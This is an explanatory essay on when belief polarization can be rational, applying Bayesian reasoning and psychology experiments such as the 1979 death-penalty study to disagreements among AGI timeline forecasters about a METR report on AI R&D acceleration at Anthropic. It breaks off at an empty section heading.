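# Rational belief polarization among AI forecasters who see the same evidence

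## What it means for forecasters to move apart on the same evidence

Belief polarization occurs when two people receive the same evidence, change their minds in opposite directions and end up further apart than they started. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s and mostly taken it as a sign of bias. Later work in philosophy and cognitive science has shown that it can also arise between people who follow the rules of probability exactly. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that outperforms humans on most tasks, make a good test case. The forecasters read much the same published results, but short-timeline forecasters expect AGI within a few years and long-timeline forecasters expect it decades from now or later.

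A result from November 2026 was read in two such ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how fast those models improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train a model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR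 added that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project made a large revision to their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and the report was the single biggest reason. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam agreed that Anthropic had sped up, but he attributed much of the speedup to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cited two economists who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. He concluded that influential forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, far overshoot what AI does in real work, and that the gap is growing.

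Something similar had happened in May 2026, when METR published an estimate of how long a software task Anthropic's Mythos model could complete. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, saw a real advance in coding but no reason to think AI was close to full generality. If each new release pushes such people further apart, must at least one of them be reasoning badly?

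### What a timeline forecast is

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The simplest timeline forecast attaches one credence to one date, for example 10% to "AGI by the end of 2030". A fuller forecast is a distribution that assigns a probability to each year and the remainder to "later or never". Adding up the probabilities for the years up to a given date gives the credence for that date, and the median is the year in which the running total reaches 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, which means that Lifland's credence in "by the end of 2027" rose from below one half to at least one half.

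A median doesn't show how a forecaster spreads probability across the years. Two forecasters can share a median of 2035 while one puts 20% on the years before 2029 and the other puts 2% there. A single result can also push different parts of one distribution in different directions. If it suggests that current methods will either succeed soon or stall for a long time, a forecaster might raise their credence in arrival by 2028 and lower their credence in arrival by 2045. Whether the timeline became "shorter" then depends on which date is used.

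Comparing forecasts also requires specifying the event. As thezvi points out, people use "timelines" for the time until a system has some capability, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and for several other things. Forecasts can rest on different assumptions too; Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Two people who say 2027 and 2035 may not disagree if they are predicting different events or assuming different policies. We can say they have moved apart only if we compare their credences in the same event, by the same date, under the same assumptions.

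### Bayes' rule in odds form

The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(E | H) / P(E | not H) × P(H) / P(not H)

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior odds are on the left, and the prior odds are at the far right. The term between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

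Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, or odds of 1 to 9. A new model then doubles the best score on some test. The forecaster thinks such a jump had a 60% chance of appearing by now if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the posterior is 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AGI arrives by 2030 in 10, and 6 of those show the jump. Of the other 90, 18 show it. AGI therefore arrives by 2030 in 6 of the 24 futures with the jump.

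Forecasters cannot tell from surprise alone which way to move. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report, a factor of at least 1.7 by November. If that speed-up had been equally improbable with and without an early superhuman researcher, observing it would not have changed the forecast of when such a researcher would arrive. To work out what it implied, Lifland and colleagues kept their existing model of AI progress and discarded every simulated future that did not match the speed-up, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions became slower again, because the remaining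 futures tended to have slower growth. They did not base their forecast on this calculation alone, but also considered whether the model itself had been wrong, which cannot be determined by filtering its outputs.

### Four things that "moving apart" can mean

People discussing AI forecasts often confuse four situations. In each example below, a short-timeline forecaster starts with a 50% probability of AGI by 2030 and a long-timeline forecaster starts with 10%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

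| Situation | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement | 50% to 25% | 10% to 4% | 40 to 21 |
| Widening gap | 50% to 75% | 10% to 25% | 40 to 50 |
| Contrary updating | 50% to 40% | 10% to 20% | 40 to 20 |
| Belief polarization | 50% to 60% | 10% to 5% | 40 to 55 |

Persistent disagreement means only that the two credences still differ after the evidence. In the example, both forecasters apply a likelihood ratio of one third, and the gap between their credences nearly halves. This is expected, since forecasters who start with different credences and update on the same likelihood ratio will usually still differ afterward.

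A widening gap is any increase in the distance between two credences, even if both people move the same way. Here both forecasters use the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier calculation, so they agree completely about the strength of the evidence, yet the gap still grows by ten percentage points. Part of the effect comes from the percentage scale. The short-timeline forecaster's odds were nine times the other's before the evidence (1 to 1 versus 1 to 9) and are still nine times the other's after it (3 to 1 versus 1 to 3). Measuring polarization among forecasters by subtracting percentages can therefore show polarization where there is none.

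Contrary updating means the two people move in opposite directions. This can bring them closer together, as in the table. If a release shows steady, moderately fast progress, someone who expected an explosive year may lower their credence, while someone who expected a plateau may raise it.

Belief polarization occurs when two forecasters update in opposite directions on the same evidence and end up further apart than before. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, write the usual case as a chain of inequalities in which the lower credence falls and the higher one rises. The priors may be equal, so two forecasters who started in agreement can also polarize. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), however, in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this pattern "divergence" and keep "belief polarization" for the case in which two people with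 opposing beliefs both grow more confident.

The November episode is hard to classify because Naam gave no credence of his own. Lifland's credence in a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 rose. Naam discounted METR's finding but did not claim that it had lengthened his timeline. If his credence stayed the same or rose by less than Lifland's, the gap between them probably widened, but the episode was belief polarization only if his credence fell. The forecasters also had evidence besides METR's report. A single shared observation is easier to find in a laboratory or a theorem. Naam relied mainly on data from inside OpenAI and Google, which he took to show AI succeeding 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes and nine minutes. Lifland and colleagues also say that many factors influenced them. Forecasters read one another as well, and Henderson (2026) notes in *Polarization and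 Disagreement* that another person's opinion can count as further evidence.

### Why polarization is puzzling

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a person's posterior odds are their prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. If two people agree on the ratio, both credences rise when it is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. Different priors can change how many percentage points each person moves, but they cannot make the two move in opposite directions.

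Jern and colleagues give the example of two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. Both see a test result showing high cholesterol, and each becomes surer of their original diagnosis. If the doctors agree on how probable that result is under each disease, Bayes' rule cannot make them move apart in this way, nor can it make each move towards the other. Both responses require the doctors to disagree about what the test shows, so anyone who regards moving together as sensible and moving apart as foolish needs to justify the distinction on other grounds.

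According to Nielsen and Stewart, evidence polarizes two people with priors strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if the person with the lower credence has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher credence has a ratio above 1. The condition also covers any finite run of evidence, since a year of model releases, for example, can be treated as one piece of evidence.

Their own example shows how this can happen even when neither person's beliefs are odd. Two polling experts are forecasting an election with four candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to the other.

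| Chance of winning the election | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Then both learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate to face the other side's stronger one, so he lowers its chance to 1/3. The second expert thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of the four, so he raises it to 2/3. Their likelihood ratios are 0.7 and about 1.43, on either side of 1 as the theorem requires.

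AI forecasters can easily differ in a similar way. METR's figure has a likelihood ratio near 1 for a forecaster who thinks that a company catching up with its rivals would have sped up anyway, and well above 1 for one who thinks that AI is causing the speedup. A ratio below 1 requires a further assumption, though not an absurd one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. A forecaster who believed that companies concentrate on such tasks when broader progress has stalled could treat a jump in the index as weak evidence against early AGI.

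A forecaster's long timeline does not tell us how well they expected AI to do on the next test. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but says longer timelines don't have to go with slower benchmark gains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people "strongly disagree" about how sharply the trend in METR's measure of task length should bend upwards, enough to produce vastly different predictions.

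### Three senses of "rational"

Whether people who polarize are rational depends on what "rational" means. In 1982 the psychologists Ross and Anderson, writing about a well-known experiment on beliefs about the death penalty, called polarization "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". Nielsen and Stewart hold that people can polarize without being irrational. They disagree with Ross and Anderson partly because they apply a different standard of rationality.

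In the weakest sense of "rational", a person is rational if they update coherently. Their credences obey the laws of probability, and when they learn E, their new credence in H equals their old credence in H given E, which is called conditionalization. The polling experts meet this standard, so polarization can be rational in this sense. Coherence does rule out switching to a more convenient likelihood ratio after seeing the result.

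On a second reading, the question is whether the way of updating can be expected to improve accuracy. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the polarization example, if AGI does arrive by 2030, the short-timeline forecaster's score improves from 0.25 to 0.16 and the long-timeline forecaster's worsens from 0.81 to about 0.90. If AGI does not arrive, the first score worsens and the second improves. When two people update in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question, one of them always moves away from the truth, but this does not show in advance that either updated badly. Judging by their own prior, people who conditionalize never expect learning something to worsen their Brier score, although they also cannot expect the next result to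 move them in a chosen direction (the martingale property). Judged by the other forecaster's prior, the same update may well be expected to reduce accuracy. An outsider who wants to know which forecaster to trust therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that both are coherent.

The most demanding reading also requires reasonable priors, including the forecaster's background beliefs about matters such as what benchmarks measure and who reports honestly. Henderson observes that background beliefs ought to affect how people take in evidence, and that the charge of bias concerns undue influence. Coherence does little to determine how much influence is undue. A forecaster might start with a credence of one in a billion in AGI by 2030 and then see ten independent results, each favoring it with a likelihood ratio of 3. The credence rises almost 60,000-fold and is still below 0.01%. Every step obeys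 Bayes' rule, so any mistake lies in what the forecaster believed before the first result.

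## Experiments on how people judge evidence against their views

The view that polarization is a reasoning error draws heavily on the death-penalty experiment that Ross and Anderson discussed in 1982. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies to read, and both groups reported becoming surer of their original positions. They measured both how the students judged the studies and how their opinions changed. Later researchers have repeatedly found biased judgments of the evidence, but they have had much more trouble finding opinions that move in opposite directions.

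### The death-penalty experiment

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure that Lord and colleagues used. The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class about their attitude to the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their views. They kept 48 students whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 on each side. Each student then read about two studies that the psychologists had invented, one supporting deterrence and one contradicting it. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The psychologists varied the order of the findings and of the methods from session to session.

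For each study, a student first received a card that stated only the finding and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the method and the criticisms made of it. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining these ratings, and rated the change in their views again.

| Mean rating, −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
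|---|---|---|
| Study for deterrence: how well done | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study against deterrence: how well done | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Study for deterrence: how convincing | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study against deterrence: how convincing | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study that supported their view (p < 0.01 in all four comparisons). Students thought well or poorly of the same method depending on whether it produced the answer they expected. However, opponents were unimpressed even by the study that supported their view.

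The reports of changed opinion are less straightforward. The figures below show attitudes to the death penalty, and the answers about deterrence follow the same pattern.

| Mean self-reported change | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding alone, for deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Finding alone, against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| With details and criticism, for deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
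| With details and criticism, against deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When students had seen only the findings, both groups shifted their views in the direction of each study's result. Supporters became a little less favorable to the death penalty after reading that it did not deter crime, and opponents became a little more favorable after reading that it did. The groups still ended up further apart because each moved more after the study that supported its view, for a net shift of +0.6 among supporters and −0.5 among opponents. People can therefore polarize after seeing two opposing results even when they move in the right direction on each one.

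Students reported moving against the evidence only after they had read the details and criticisms. Supporters then reported shifting towards the death penalty after the study that contradicted deterrence, and opponents reported shifting away from it after the study that supported deterrence. Over both studies, the shifts came to +1.5 for supporters and −1.7 for opponents, again well beyond chance. But Lord and colleagues tabulated averages without variances, so readers cannot tell whether most of the 24 supporters moved a little or a few moved a lot. It is also unclear whether the smaller figures, such as the opponents' +0.4, differ from no change.

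### Which part of this is supposed to be a mistake

Lord and colleagues accepted that someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. They objected that the students, having used their belief to decide which evidence was sound, then counted that evidence as new support for the belief. Biased assimilation, in the full sense, includes both steps. The quality ratings measure only the first, and as Guess and Coppock point out, a person can rate a study as poor and still learn something from it.

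The political scientists Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, give the example of a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, heard from a dozen co-workers and concluded that the employee is not doing a good job. Another co-worker then calls the employee very capable. The supervisor can reasonably think this report is probably wrong, even though nothing marks it as less reliable than the others. But the supervisor has no reason to think worse of the employee because of it.

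They make the point exact with a model in which a belief is a bell curve, with a best guess m and a variance s² that expresses uncertainty. A new report gives the value x, and its random errors have variance e². Bayes' rule then gives a new best guess:

m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that AGI is 20 years away, with a standard deviation of 4 years (s² = 16). A new analysis puts it 8 years away, but the forecaster thinks such analyses are rough (e² = 48). The fraction s²/(s² + e²) is 16/64, or one quarter, so the best guess drops by a quarter of the 12-year difference, to 17 years. The new standard deviation is about 3.5 years. Eight years is now about 2.6 standard deviations below the best guess, so the forecaster gives AGI about a 0.5% chance of arriving that soon. The forecaster has moved three years towards the analysis but is still almost certain that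 its estimate is too early.

In this model, the more people distrust evidence, the less it shifts their beliefs, but no amount of distrust reverses the direction of the shift. This result assumes that errors are random. Jern and colleagues show that a belief about how researchers slant their results can change the conclusion. Still, the model shows why people's low ratings of evidence against their views cannot replace measuring their beliefs.

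### When there is only one result, or people choose what to read

With two conflicting studies, each side can give more weight to the one it prefers, which isn't possible in an experiment with a single piece of evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Batson gave Christian believers and nonbelievers an invented report of archaeological evidence against the Resurrection. According to Gerber and Green, among those who accepted the report as factual, 11 believers became somewhat firmer in their faith and 8 nonbelievers became more skeptical. The believers' response is hard to attribute to distrust of the source, since they had accepted the report. The result comes from 19 people, though Batson reported that the difference was statistically significant.

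Plous (1991) gave people with different views on nuclear power a description of an averted catastrophe, and their beliefs about nuclear safety moved apart. He attributed this to biased processing. But a near-accident can be evidence that safeguards work or that dangerous failures happen, so both sides can accept every detail of the report and still draw the lesson they expected.

In another experiment often cited for polarization, Liberman and Chaiken (1992) showed women scientific evidence on whether coffee contributes to fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. Coffee drinkers and nondrinkers started with roughly equal beliefs. After reading evidence for the link, both groups became more convinced of it, but the nondrinkers moved further. The main result was therefore a widening gap between groups that both moved with the evidence. Oddly, nondrinkers who instead read evidence against the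 link also became more convinced of the danger, which is consistent with people updating against the evidence.

In all these studies, people brought their own opinions, along with any other differences between those who held opposing views. Darley and Gross (1983) created the difference between groups themselves, in an experiment described in *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2013). They told one randomly chosen group that a child came from a wealthy background and another that she came from a poor one. Both groups then watched the same film of her taking an oral test, in which she got some questions right and others wrong. The first group now rated her reading ability higher than before, and the second rated it lower. One difference in background information was enough to move their ratings in opposite directions after the same mixed performance. This is one of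 the better results in support of polarization, although it concerns first impressions of a stranger rather than long-held convictions.

Taber and Lodge (2006) asked participants to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action and, in one part of the work, let them choose which arguments to read. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger and tended to seek them out, and those with strong views or more political knowledge ended with more extreme attitudes. Taber and Lodge concluded that people often cannot "escape the pull of their prior attitudes". In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2021) credits them with bringing the theory of motivated reasoning into political science. The theory holds that people interpret evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want.

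When participants chose their own reading, two people who moved apart had not necessarily seen the same evidence, so the result is less relevant to polarization in the strict sense, though perhaps closer to how people follow AI news. It also does not show how common such selection is outside the laboratory. The earlier surveys that Gerber and Green reviewed gave little support to the idea that people choose political information according to whether they expect to agree with it.

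### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

Lord and colleagues asked their students how much their opinions had changed, rather than measuring those opinions before and after the evidence and taking the difference. Someone who has just written an essay defending a position may well say they now hold it more strongly, even if they would rate their opinion the same on an ordinary scale as they did a week earlier.

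Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared the two methods over four studies. Participants' judgments of the evidence were substantially slanted on both controversial issues. Their reported changes of opinion about capital punishment also polarized, more so among people with extreme views. But the polarization disappeared when the researchers compared opinions measured before and after the evidence. Essays that participants wrote about their views at the end also showed hardly any trace of the changes they had reported. Munro and Ditto (1997) found the same discrepancy with evidence for and against stereotypes about homosexuality. Their participants reported moving apart, but direct measurements did not confirm this.

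Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished two kinds of change among people who seem to polarize. Some people begin with a moderate opinion and end with an extreme one. Others begin without much of an opinion and end with a moderate one, which Kuhn and Lao preferred to call "articulating a position". They found that the first kind of change happens only infrequently after mixed evidence. They also argued that thinking about the topic causes these changes more than anything in the evidence itself.

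The measured results do not all agree. Guess and Coppock write that no replication of the 1979 experiment using direct measurement has found polarization, but Gerber and Green cite a capital-punishment study by Pomerantz and colleagues (1995) that did. By contrast, *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) measured the opinions of 187 undergraduates before and after giving them information either for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, and supporters did not change significantly.

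### Adding a comparison group

Guess and Coppock criticized the 1979 experiment for lacking a comparison group as well as for how it measured opinion. Every student saw one study on each side, so the experiment could not separate changes caused by the evidence from changes caused by spending an hour rating, defending and rethinking a strong opinion.

A 2014 replication of the 1979 experiment, run online with 118 people, produced almost the same results. The original finding was therefore not a fluke, whatever the experiment's flaws. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that supported deterrence 3.2 points better conducted than the study that contradicted it, while opponents rated the second study 2.8 points better. The groups again reported shifting in opposite directions, supporters by +2.6 points and opponents by −3.1. These shifts were larger than in 1979, possibly because people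 answered with an online slider.

The 118 people belonged to a larger experiment, in which Guess and Coppock randomly assigned roughly 680 participants to different amounts of evidence. Some read two studies for deterrence, some two against, some one of each, and others read null reports that favored neither side. This let the researchers estimate how much each extra study changed people's belief in deterrence, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among liberals, a study for deterrence raised the belief by about 0.30 and a study against it lowered the belief by about 0.18. Conservatives were much more favorable to the death penalty to begin with. Among them, a study for deterrence had no clear effect, but a study against it lowered the belief by about 0.50, the largest change in either group, even though they had the most reason to resist that evidence.

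Their second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. Arguments for a higher minimum raised the amount that Democrats wanted by about $1.50 an hour and the amount that Republicans wanted by about 80 cents. Arguments against a higher minimum lowered the amount by about $1.40 for Democrats and $1.05 for Republicans. A third experiment, on gun control, produced smaller and less consistent effects. It also produced the only hint of a reversal, in which people who cared little about the issue became slightly more supportive of gun control after reading evidence against it. That effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

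Coppock has since argued from many such experiments that persuasion happens "in parallel", with opposing groups moving in the same direction by small and similar amounts. He grants that this claim is too broad if applied to every person and every message. The experiments are evidence against polarization as the usual response of opposing groups, but they don't rule it out for some individuals. If most conservatives moved slightly towards a study's conclusion and a few moved sharply away, the group's average could still move towards it.

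These experiments also leave open whether changing people's beliefs changes what they support. In the death-penalty experiment, studies supporting deterrence changed beliefs about deterrence but had almost no effect on support for the death penalty. People support or oppose it for other reasons, such as the risk of executing the innocent. Similarly, two people can read evidence that AGI is closer, both shorten their timelines, and disagree more than before about whether to welcome AGI.

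Later studies have also failed to find reliable evidence of backfire, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably backfired. Peffley and Hurwitz had reported a related effect, in which white Americans became more favorable to the death penalty after learning that it falls disproportionately on Black people. Butler, Nyhan and colleagues, in *Revisiting white backlash*, looked for this effect in two studies, one with a nationally representative sample, and did not find it.

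Gerber and Green also checked whether opposing groups respond differently to events outside the laboratory. They used yearly figures for approval of the US president among Democrats, Republicans and independents from 1953 to 1988. Approval levels differed greatly between Democrats and Republicans, but they rose and fell together from year to year, with a correlation of 0.77. Gerber and Green then tested whether supporters of a party responded less than independents did to news that was bad for their side, and found no significant evidence that they did. The data end in 1988, so partisans may respond differently now. But it is hard to see how approval in the two parties could have moved together so closely for 35 years if people routinely turned bad news into support for their own side.

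### What holds up, and how it applies to forecasters

The finding that people judge evidence by whether it agrees with them is robust. Researchers who failed to find polarization still found this tendency, and it isn't confined to undergraduates or to politics. Koehler (1993) found that parapsychologists and critics of parapsychology both gave lower ratings to studies that contradicted their views. He found the same effect when he gave people preconceptions about fictitious scientific questions. People can also judge whoever presents the evidence in this way. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) observe that partisans often see hostile bias in news coverage that most nonpartisans consider even-handed, and they attribute this to the same tendency.

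Expecting one's judgments to be checked can weaken the effect. Schuette and Fazio (1995) found that participants' opinions on the death penalty strongly predicted how they rated the research, except among those who expected their ratings to be compared with an expert panel's. Forecasters whose predictions will be scored are in a somewhat similar position, but their scores arrive years later and measure the accuracy of their forecasts, whereas Schuette and Fazio's participants expected a check on their evaluation of the research itself.

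People's views reliably appear to move in opposite directions when they describe their own changes of mind, but only occasionally when researchers measure the change. Some recent work suggests that people may polarize less than they should. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 American adults in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025). Participants read about a patient who had one of four diseases, two variants of each of two types. One group learned that the first type was more common, and the other group learned that the second type was. A test that was right 70% of the time then gave two conflicting results, one for each type.

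In one condition, the two test results indicated the common variant of the type that a participant already thought likelier and the rare variant of the other type. Anyone applying Bayes' rule exactly should have become more confident in the favored type, going from 65% to 83%. The two groups favored different types, so the same results should have moved them further apart. Of the participants in this condition, 45% became more confident, against 31% in a control condition where the results should have changed nothing, but the average size of the change was hardly different. The participants behaved most like a simulated reasoner that can consider only two hypotheses at once. Nobody had a stake in the patient's diagnosis, so the experiment provides little evidence about convictions, but it does count against the assumption that human limitations always push people further apart.

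None of these experiments tested AI forecasters, who know far more about their subject than the participants did and often have a public reputation tied to one answer. Still, slanted judgments are common enough that we should expect them here too. A forecaster with long timelines will probably find the flaws in a steep capability trend sooner than the flaws in a flat one, and a forecaster with short timelines will do the opposite. Naam's objections to METR's finding and the AI Futures Project's readiness to build on it are compatible with this, but either side could instead be right about the evidence. We should also be careful with forecasters' reports of their own updates, such as that a disappointing release has "lengthened my timelines", because Miller and colleagues found this kind of self-report to be a poor guide. Credences recorded before and after the release would be better evidence.

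## How a background belief can reverse what a result shows

Lord and colleagues faulted the students in their study for using a belief to dismiss a study and then counting the remaining evidence as new support for the same belief. Jern and colleagues showed that someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly will sometimes do this too. It can happen when what a result shows depends on something besides the hypothesis, and people disagree about that other thing.

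Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators agree that white has the stronger position. One thinks Smith is playing white and becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. The other thinks Smith is playing black and becomes more confident that Jones is better. Neither has misjudged the evidence, because they agree about the position and about what counts as good chess. One of them is wrong about who is playing white. They could settle that by asking, but no one can give AI forecasters a similar answer when they disagree about what a benchmark measures.

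### Diagrams of what affects what

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the probabilities of the second. A variable with no incoming arrows has a prior. Every other variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the simplest network, H → D, a hypothesis H affects the data D, and the table for D holds two numbers, P(D | H) and P(D | not H).

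Jern and colleagues set a strict condition that two people can disagree only about the priors and must share the diagram and all the tables. If they also disagreed about the tables, they could draw almost any pair of conclusions from the same result. Under this condition, the diagram H → D never produces contrary updating, because both people use the same likelihood ratio.

Adding a third variable V, which stands for some background matter, can let two people move in opposite directions on the same evidence, but only in some networks. In a first family of networks, every route from a prior to the data runs through the hypothesis. An example is V → H → D, where V is whether a patient smokes, H is whether the patient has a disease, and D is a test result. Two doctors who disagree about whether the patient smokes will disagree about the disease. But if the test responds only to the disease,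 they agree on how probable the result is in a patient who has it and in one who doesn't, so they must move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues proved that people must move in the same direction in every network of this family.

In the second family, at least one route from the background variable to the data bypasses the hypothesis. To see why this matters, consider how a person works out P(D | H) when V also affects the data:

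P(D | H) = P(D | H and V) × P(V | H) + P(D | H and not V) × P(not V | H)

The two people agree on how probable the data are in each case, but they disagree about V, so they weight the cases differently. Their averages can differ enough that one person's likelihood ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1.

The second family includes three of the three-variable networks. Jern and colleagues filled in each network's probability tables at random 20,000 times, each time giving two simulated people different random priors, and counted how often the two polarized. They ran this simulation once with probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and once with probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1.

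| Network | Probabilities near 0 or 1 | Probabilities drawn evenly |
|---|---|---|
| V and H both affect D | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| V affects both H and D (V has four values) | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| V affects both H and D, and H also affects D | 6.4% | 8.0% |

Polarization therefore doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often it occurs in life, because the random tables are not a sample of real problems and the count included shifts as small as a thousandth of a percentage point. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp proved that in these simulations two people move towards each other exactly as often as they move apart. Each network in the two families allows both outcomes or neither, so none supports the common view that only moving together is reasonable.

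### The death-penalty experiment as a network

Jern and colleagues used the first network in the table to show how the students in the 1979 experiment might have polarized without bias. H is the hypothesis that the death penalty deters murder, and V is that most experts think it does. Everyone accepts these probabilities that a given study will find deterrence:

| | Most experts think it deters | Most experts think it doesn't |
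|---|---|---|
| It deters | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It doesn't | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Studies usually reach the correct result when the experts are right. If the experts are wrong, their expectations bias results away from the truth enough that a study is equally likely to come out either way. A supporter of the death penalty has a credence of 0.8 that it deters crime and 0.2 that most experts believe it does. An opponent has credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in the same two claims.

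Both then read one study against deterrence and one for it. If the experts are right, the probability of that pair is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. The supporter, who thinks the experts doubt deterrence, takes this as a reason to believe in it:

- It deters: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1744
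- It doesn't: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.0244

Dividing 0.1744 by the total gives a posterior of 0.88. The opponent's figures mirror these, so the opponent's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

The network also reproduces some of the detail in the original data. The supporter would drop to 0.67 after the opposing study alone, and the opponent would rise to 0.33 after the supporting study alone. Both people move in the direction of each finding, yet they end up further apart, as the students did when they had seen only the findings. The network can't explain why supporters reported becoming more in favour of the death penalty after reading the details of the study against it.

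A more serious problem is that this explanation only works if both sides believe the experts are against them. But Lord and colleagues picked students who thought most of the research supported their own view. If the supporter has a credence of 0.8 that the experts are on the supporter's side, and the opponent 0.2, the same two studies bring them closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31. Believing that the research supports your view isn't quite the same as believing that the experts do, but it is close enough to make the explanation doubtful.

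Their second explanation requires no assumption about experts. Here V is the strength of the deterrent effect, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), and "it deters" means a strength of 3 or 4. The supporter gives the four strengths probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the opponent gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A study reports the true strength 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If one study reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one, a moderate effect (2 or 3) becomes less likely, since both studies would have to be wrong. Most of the lost probability moves to the extreme each person already favored, so the supporter's probability that it deters rises from 0.8 to 0.85, while the opponent's falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

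Jern and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out such explanations from the published data, though some of their networks make even this modest claim hard to accept. For Batson's study, in which believers became firmer in their faith after reading a report against the Resurrection, they suppose that a Christian worldview leads people to expect challenges to their faith, so one more challenge fits that worldview. But the network treats the report only as a challenge to faith and leaves out its content. Someone who accepted the report as factual had also learned of evidence that Jesus was not divine.

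Jern and colleagues argue that some patterns of belief change break Bayes' rule under every set of background beliefs. For example, a gambler breaks it if he becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. So we can still call some responses irrational, even if we can always add another background belief.

### A benchmark jump that two forecasters read differently

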